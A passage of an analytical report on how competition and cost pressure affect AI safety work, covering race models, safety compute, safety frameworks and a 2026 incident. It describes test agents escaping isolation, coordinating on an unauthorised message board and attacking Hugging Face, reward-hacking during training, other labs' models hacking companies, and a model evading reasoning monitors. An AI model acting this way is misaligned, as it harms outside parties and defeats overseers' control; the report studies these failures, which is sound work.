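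Before the launch, the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It weighed their doubts against the results and launched the update. NASA's managers had also preferred data to the engineers' unease about cold weather. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later promised to let such doubts block a launch even when the results are good.

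OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a rival, so the case is poor evidence that haste caused the failure. It does show commercial pressure affecting the training itself, because consumer products compete for users' approval and OpenAI was directly training the model to win it.

### Faster releases and a stock-market listing

Leading developers now release models weeks apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. By October 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also discussed Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. That is five models in eleven months in just one of the company's product lines. At that pace, a 20-business-day test would take about 40% of the time between releases, and two successors would be released during six months of testing, the length of GPT-4's.

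Frequent releases could make each release safer, because each model differs less from the last and staff can reasonably reuse earlier test results. But small differences add up, so a developer could go a year without a thorough new test while its models changed a great deal, as Alaska Airlines lengthened its greasing intervals a little at a time. Nobody has published figures that would show whether this is happening.

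Selling shares to the public adds another kind of pressure. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It also warned that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline", because they have become better at concealing their aims. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He adds that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If he is right, the company is citing competition as its reason for speeding up work that it describes as getting harder to check.

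Investors expect a lot of Anthropic. Its revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz called "not good growth". He puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company needs either rapid growth or more investors. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that barely met analysts' forecasts, and a publicly traded AI developer will face such forecasts every quarter.

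Anthropic's shareholders have less power than most companies' shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Investors therefore can't easily replace managers who delay a model. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive to raise money for chips. The listing is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on safety work.

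### An experiment with a simulated race

Company records rarely show what someone would have done without a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the choice under controlled conditions by pairing people recruited online as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the first five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of money, while a single round paid between 0.6 and 2.4.

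Unsafe choices increased the risk of losing everything. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each person's general attitude to risk would matter. Neither prediction held up among the 338 participants. They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of that participant choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as they were if the opponent had also chosen Safe. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

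The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that ignored players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

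The game's rules may also explain part of the effect. Only players who won or tied could lose their money, so someone who expected to lose the game could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment without expecting any risk. A company that trails in AI, by contrast, would still suffer from a catastrophe. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show whether people would have played more safely without one.

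### Two companies and a moving safety limit

Economists have studied when it makes sense for each company to race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

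In a simplified example with invented numbers, firms A and B are level and exactly at the safe limit, which advances at half of full speed. A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 60% and lowers its rival's by 40%. Each firm's profit grows by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both keep to the safe pace.

If the firms slow down together, each therefore loses 10 percentage points of growth, which is worthwhile if the danger beyond the limit is more than 10% a year. A firm in the lead that drops to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing loses half of its own 60%, or 30 points, so it will slow down only if the danger is above 30% a year.

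The table gives the value of all future profits as a multiple of the current year's, assuming the firms discount them at 30% a year.

| Danger beyond the limit, per year | Both race | Both keep to the safe pace | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Both race |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5.0 | Either |
| 40% | 2.0 | 5.0 | Both keep to the safe pace |

In the middle row, both firms can end up racing even though both would be better off at the safe pace. If A is sure that B will race whatever happens, A gains nothing by slowing down, because the danger depends on whichever firm is in front. But if A expects B to hold back as long as A does, holding back makes sense. In the bottom row, a threat to race regardless isn't believable, because any firm that got in front would want to wait.

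Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a model, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. This probably matters in practice, since AI companies use models internally before release. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and firms would hold back more readily if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

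Unlike Rasmussen's workers, the firms in the model know exactly where the safe limit is and how dangerous it is to cross it. If both firms believed the danger was 5% a year when it was actually 20%, they would race, each believing its calculations were correct.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies in an invented scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with 69 months if a common rule bound them all. When only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, so it is not very surprising that the contest explains most of their speed. Gan argues that the voluntary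 accord six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

### A race and a gradient

In these models, each company chooses its best response to its rival's actions. The cost gradient doesn't depend on this calculation, because an employee who shortens a test plan to finish by Thursday may not know what competitors are doing.

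A credible agreement to slow down would remove the reason to hurry if companies are racing strategically. If their staff are instead responding to launch dates and growth targets, an agreement would help only as far as those changed too. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from seven days in February 2025 to three weeks in August, although OpenAI had much the same rivals throughout. This suggests that how each launch is planned matters a good deal, as well as competition.

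When leaders of a company decide that they must not fall behind competitors, their decision probably often reaches testers as a deadline. Boeing's response to Airbus likewise became a countdown to the first flight. Two people who worked at AI developers have described problems with safety work, but neither described anyone deciding to accept more danger. According to The State of AI, an Anthropic employee, Coxon, said in 2026 that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter, that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it.

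### Competition can reward reliability

Competition also gives companies a reason to avoid releasing bad products. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, and Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to customers disliking several of its models. A company whose agents delete files or leak data will lose business to one whose agents don't, so some safety work pays for itself. Rose's study of US airlines likewise found no rise in accidents after deregulation.

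Many experts nevertheless think that competition does more harm than good. Competition between developers or states ranked among the five most severe of 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. But they were pessimistic about most of the risks, and rated 18 of the 24 at 10% or more.

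Whether market forces improve safety probably depends on who gets hurt. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that they encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents with their products but do too little about catastrophes that harm people who never bought anything. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the risk of causing damage worth ten times its assets deters it no more than the risk of damage that would just bankrupt it. Trout proposes compulsory insurance, a remedy he has an interest in because he works for a company that insures AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which supports him on the size of the problem.

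Customers are also unlikely to notice a skipped test for biological weapons, because the model writes code just as well without it. Competition should therefore weaken tests for rare disasters first. But under OpenAI's 2025 rules, tests for misuse could block a launch, while checks for deception and false statements, which customers do notice, mostly served to track progress. A written rule can apparently protect a test that no customer is asking for, at least while the rule stays in force.

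## Compute, staff effort and the warnings before the Hugging Face incident

A written rule can protect a safety test, but the test still needs chips to run on and people to read the results. AI now produces so much of the companies' code and research that people can't review all of it closely.

### How much computing power goes to safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses the best-known pledge of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this work, called Superalignment, less than a year later, after its two leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported that it never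 received the promised share.

Keeping the promise would have become easier every year. OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Capacity equal to 20% of the mid-2023 total would have been about 7% of the total a year later and about 2% a year after that.

Companies' accounts don't usually show what they spend on safety. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers separated research compute from other compute but had no line for safety. Anthropic published a figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. From 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven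 research took about 12%.

The 6% comes from one week, and Gan points out that it is based on best-effort labels. It also leaves out the chips that serve customers. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026. If research had used all the rest, safety would have received about 4–5% of the total, and less if free users took up much of the remainder.

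It is hard to say whether that is too little. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers argued in 2024 that at least a third of research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. But some safety research is cheap. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine Claude agents worked on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Monitoring thousands of agents costs more, because the cost rises with the amount they write.

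OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. One percent of the 2026 figure is $500 million.

### Who gives up the chips

Gan built an economic model to ask whether extra computing power for safety should come from serving customers or from capability research, which makes AI models stronger. The imaginary company starts with 50% of its chips on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. At full speed, it faces the same 75% chance of catastrophe as the companies in Gan's race model. Gan took that figure from a forecasting group's worked example.

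In the model, half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated chips, since staff also learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of chips devoted to safety. With a safety share of s percent, the company learns at ½ + ½√(s/5) times its starting rate. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about 20%, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% does so by about 36%. If customers give up the chips needed to reach 14.8%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. Using more of those chips early lowers it to 51%, because early knowledge reduces all the later danger.

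Taking chips from capability research gives safety work more time but delays better models. In Gan's model, halving the research share postpones the finish by only 4.1 months out of 18, because the company's stock of chips doubles every six months. Capability research becomes the cheaper source of chips for safety work when it already uses more than about 64% of them. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its 2026 compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that research may be above the 64% threshold, although the 73% also includes free users and internal use.

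Gan varies the assumptions and shows that these results depend heavily on them. What Gan found in Anthropic's prospectus may be more useful for the migration theory. The company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", reports that demand has exceeded capacity, and plans its use "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". In Gan's model, a regulator can see and fix the three shares. At a company that plans only the total, safety's share could fall without anyone deciding to cut it. If a safety team uses the same amount of compute while total research compute doubles every six months, its share falls from 6% to 3% in half a year and to 1.5% in a year.

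That would be a very pure case of migration, and it could happen while the safety team's budget looked stable. But a single week's figure can't show a trend, so outsiders can't tell whether it is happening. Anthropic has proposed that companies report such figures, and a second figure would be more informative than the first.

### Too much to check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Claude writes more than 80% of that code according to The Next Web, and more than 90% according to The Decoder. If engineers spent the same hours on review as before, each line would get an eighth as much review time.

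The Decoder also reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as one would expect from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose review takes 20% of the time on a programming job and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The job then takes 28% as long as before, and review takes up about 70% of that time. A manager looking for the next saving would now start with review, even if nobody's opinion of it had changed.

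Anthropic has handed part of the reviewing to a program. In a test on the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service, the program would have caught roughly a third, according to The Next Web. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, so the program is worth having as an extra reviewer. The figure doesn't show what would happen if the program replaced people, because that depends on how many bugs people catch that the program misses.

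People have also become less involved in the individual steps. Anthropic studied seven months of sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that users typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

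Approval is also shifting to software. OpenAI recommends that customers of its coding agent use a mode called auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out and either blocks them or asks the user. This is probably safer than relying on a tired person to approve dozens of requests in an afternoon, so a fall in the share of actions approved by humans doesn't by itself show that the safety margin is shrinking. To show that, a company would have to publish how many harmful actions got through under human approval and under auto-review.

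It is just as hard to review agents' actions afterward. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Working ten hours a day, they could have spent about eight minutes on each transcript, with no time left for the messages. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026),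 one of the models the researchers relied on, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident.

### The warnings, in order

OpenAI's staff had several chances to anticipate the Hugging Face incident. The company gives the dates in its technical report and in a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who led the response in July didn't know about the board |
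| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and closed the holes they knew of |
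| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was its own agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

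The alert of 27 June is the most troubling entry, because the responders knew which test was responsible and that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. Eight days later, by OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the outage still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Another team had seen the same behaviour a month before the June alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

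Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI stopped it on 5 July, repaired the software and restarted it two days later. Rebuilding the service incidentally wiped the message board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July. Staff had treated the outage as a security fault with a technical fix and hadn't yet asked why the agents kept trying to get round their restrictions.

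The delay since May may also have made the agents more dangerous. OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents had the unauthorised message board and internet access. The company later found that some kinds of cheating became more common during one of the training runs, and that training had rewarded some of it. In most of the industrial cases, the hazard stayed the same while people adapted to pressure, but here the hazard itself may have changed with each week of inaction.

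Staff had also saved effort in preparing the tests, though probably not on purpose. The hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those seem to be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. An expert needs a lot of time to establish that a hacking task can't be solved, and leaving a broken task in a test normally only makes the score slightly wrong.

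### The safeguards that weren't running

OpenAI ran the hacking tests with fewer protections than it puts on the models its customers use. Afterward, it checked what the missing protections would have done.

| Safeguard | During the tests | What OpenAI found later |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking work | Off | They would have flagged the test's answers as unsafe |
| The standing instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions use | Replaced by simpler ones | They can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold |
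| Auto-review | Not used | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| Chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works | Not running | The current version would have alerted security more than a day before the break-in |

Turning off the filters made sense because the tests measure how good a model is at hacking, and a filter that refuses hacking tasks would hide that. The same argument doesn't work for the monitors, because a program that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't change the agent's score. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. Its explanation is that monitoring had historically concentrated on coding rather than research.

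The claim that monitors would have given more than a day's warning is probably somewhat optimistic. OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, which is much easier than designing monitors before an incident happens. Still, even a mediocre monitor would probably have flagged something, since the agents explicitly discussed whether their attack was allowed.

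OpenAI now requires these monitors on all training and testing in which a sufficiently capable model can use tools, and is putting "significantly more compute" into them. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test effectively continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

### Money, habit or missing information

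Cost pressure has some support as an explanation, because monitoring uses chips, the most capable agents write the most text to monitor, and OpenAI spent more on monitoring only after the attack. But OpenAI wasn't economising on the tests themselves. It gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). So it had the compute and chose to spend it on the agents rather than on monitoring them. Cost also can't explain the missing standing instructions, which use almost no computing power. A launch date is a weak explanation too, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, although it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time.

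Normalization of deviance fits the June alert better than the rest. In a test of hacking ability, an alert about hacking looks like a sign that the test is working. The engineers who called the shuttle's foam strikes "in-family" made a similar judgement. But normalization requires a series of such judgements, and the published record has only one. In July the staff shut the service down and repaired it rather than accept what they found.

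The best-supported explanation is that people lacked the whole picture. One team knew about the message board in May and on-call responders knew in June, but the leaders in July did not. Facts about MCAS were similarly scattered among Boeing's engineers in the 737 MAX case. Rasmussen described this kind of failure, in which information does not travel upward. OpenAI has more or less accepted this explanation, since its remedies include rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who may stop a run.

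There is reason to be cautious about the scattered-knowledge explanation, though, because it is the least embarrassing of the three for OpenAI, and almost everything known about who knew what comes from the company. The explanation is also incomplete, because the on-call staff who let the June test continue had seen enough to stop it.

Other companies had the same gap, which makes it less likely that one careless team was to blame. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Axios reports a similar admission from Meta. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the labs often haven't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

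The most likely common cause is a shared idea of where danger starts. People who think a model becomes risky at release will put the strongest protections there and treat internal tests as a safe place to remove them. In Rasmussen's terms, the perceived boundary was at release, while the safety boundary had moved inside the company as models became better at hacking. The margin disappeared without anyone needing to take a shortcut. In 2026, OpenAI's staff were doing roughly what would have been harmless with a weaker model a few years earlier.

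This differs from migration as Rasmussen described it, because the boundary moved more than OpenAI did. Cost and effort probably kept OpenAI from noticing sooner, because extending monitors to every research test is expensive and, until July, seemed to protect against very little. Closing the gap has also proved difficult. In late September, after tightening its controls, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

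### What nobody has explained

The published reports give times and technical causes but hardly any reasons. OpenAI doesn't say why the observation in May went no further, who decided on 27 June that the test could continue, or what that person thought would happen. It doesn't say whether anyone had proposed running the monitors on research tests and been turned down, as Boeing's engineers were when they proposed synthetic airspeed. Nor does it say who approved the restart on 7 July, or whether a schedule depended on it. By OpenAI's dates, the three alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, when fewer people are normally at work, but it doesn't say whether that mattered. According to Forlini, OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents.

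The outside researchers couldn't fill these gaps. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May observation and the detection on 19 July. METR says OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also outside the scope. So the researchers studied what the agents did and why, and no outsider has reviewed what the staff did. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

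OpenAI says it is still examining the practices behind its slow response. Its motives may become clearer if someone compels it to hand over messages and minutes, as Congress did with Boeing. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company by late August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios.

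## Written safety limits at AI companies and how they have been revised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish their written safety limits in safety frameworks, which are attempts to define the safety boundary before anyone reaches it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so outsiders can see how the limits changed and what reasons the companies gave.

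### One limit, from threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a capability threshold called "High" for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could give a novice with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021 could.

To check whether a model has reached the threshold, testers run automated evaluations on five stages of making such a weapon, from the idea to its release. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. A score above a preset level suggests that the model has crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence and can ask for more, such as a laboratory study.

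If the group decides that the model is over the threshold, then before release OpenAI must protect it against theft and show that malicious users can't get the dangerous help from it. OpenAI could show this with refusals that hold up against trickery, by monitoring use, or by restricting access to trusted people. OpenAI's executives make the decision after the group gives its recommendation.

A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert create a dangerous new agent, or could do all the work without human involvement. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

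In Rasmussen's terms, the threshold is a written version of the perceived boundary, and the test score is the alarm. Nobody knows how far either is from the real boundary. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and the result may understate the model's ability further if the model recognises the test.

### OpenAI's provision for careless rivals

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. In announcing the replacement, OpenAI described a new provision under which it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework itself, however, OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and could then lower its safeguards only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change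 and stay more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a rival's model readily explains how to make a weapon, an attacker will use that one, and strict filters at OpenAI prevent very little. But every company could reason the same way, and the least careful developer would then influence everyone's standards. The provision also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

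OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. The 2023 version had set a Critical level for content with persuasive power "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations instead. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing.

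OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the same month it revised the framework, and The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after the reports of shortened safety testing. OpenAI gave its release pace as one reason to rely more on automated tests, with occasional slower, deeper checks, writing that "more frequent deployments require scalable evaluations". This is very direct evidence of time pressure on a written limit, although it doesn't show that the automated tests were worse.

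### Had OpenAI passed its own limit?

After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, several critics argued that the models involved had reached the Critical level for hacking and that OpenAI should therefore have halted their development. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, quotes Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thought "a plain reading" of the framework supported this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network asked OpenAI to explain itself. An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report, but didn't say whether the models met the standard.

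Under the definition, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Johnson saw room for dispute over the first criterion, since the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. The second seems closer to being met, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But people could still dispute whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, or whether what many cooperating agents achieve counts as the capability of one model.

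OpenAI indicated its position indirectly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it wrote that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it named a different model, Astra, as the first to reach Critical. OpenAI did not explain in either document why the attack fell short of the definition.

A similar dispute had arisen in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High for hacking. Critics told Fortune that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI replied that these applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which this model hadn't shown. That phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column of required safeguards lists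 the measure without that condition. OpenAI's reading, which was the less expensive one for the company, is possible but not the most natural.

The rule about halting became relevant when OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused the activities that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had also stopped some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

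The written limit did slow OpenAI down, and the company bore real costs. But OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, because it announced that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were adequate at the same time. It made both judgements itself, four weeks after it first suspected that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to, which weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on.

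OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition on 1 September.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than OpenAI has. It logs the changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the table shows the main changes that loosened it.

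| Date | Before | After | Anthropic's reason | In the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Every six months | Frequent tests crowded out better ones | OpenAI had released o1-preview a month earlier |
| October 2024 | A sixfold buffer between the tests and the danger level | Informal estimates | Nobody can yet predict the right buffer | As above |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level in advance | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Thresholds don't come in neat groups | GPT-4.5 had come out a month earlier |
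| May 2025 | Security standard leaves out only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Leaves out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft isn't the likeliest route to harm | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A company plan, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | A developer that paused alone would leave the pace to the least careful | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out that month |
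| July 2026 | AI counts as dangerously speeding up research if progress doubles | Not if overall progress is steady, however much of it AI contributes | The limit should catch runaway acceleration | GPT-5.6 Sol came out that summer |

The most important revision is the one Anthropic made in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its policy, from 2025, still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Since February, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

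Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and its reasoning is close to that in OpenAI's provision on rivals. But OpenAI's provision applies only after a rival has acted carelessly, whereas Anthropic changed its policy beforehand, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. Neither condition covers the most likely situation, in which a less careful rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing then too. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms suggests that such conditional promises can work, but only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have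 enough information.

Under the July change, half of all progress could depend on AI without the threshold counting as crossed. This would happen if progress without AI's help had fallen to half its old pace and AI doubled it, bringing the overall rate back to normal. Anthropic argues that a steady rate gives no reason to expect an explosion. That is reasonable, but the revision came when ruling out the threshold was already getting harder. In February, two weeks before its rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged this difficulty with an earlier version of the threshold.

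Events since then have gone the other way. In early November, Anthropic said that its current models had not crossed the threshold but that future ones might soon (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*). On 19 November, Techkoll relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy ahead of its stock-market flotation. Eleven days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The timing of the pause suggests that the company was not simply giving way to market pressure.

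### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, with critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 it added security recommendations and a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. In September 2025 it added the risks of models resisting shutdown and of "harmful manipulation", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In April 2026, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set earlier warning levels and a stricter standard for security against theft.

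Google justified each revision by saying that models and the understanding of their risks had advanced. Its rivals released models in the same months, including GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so competition doesn't automatically lead a company to loosen its framework. Google added manipulation as a risk category five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The two categories aren't identical, but the evidence is unlikely to have clearly supported both decisions.

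Adding a risk to a list commits a company to less, however, when the company also decides how much protection that risk requires. The independent review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the latest version of the framework an improvement but finds its governance section thin and its outside accountability limited. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, Google says its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

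### Pressure, or badly drawn limits

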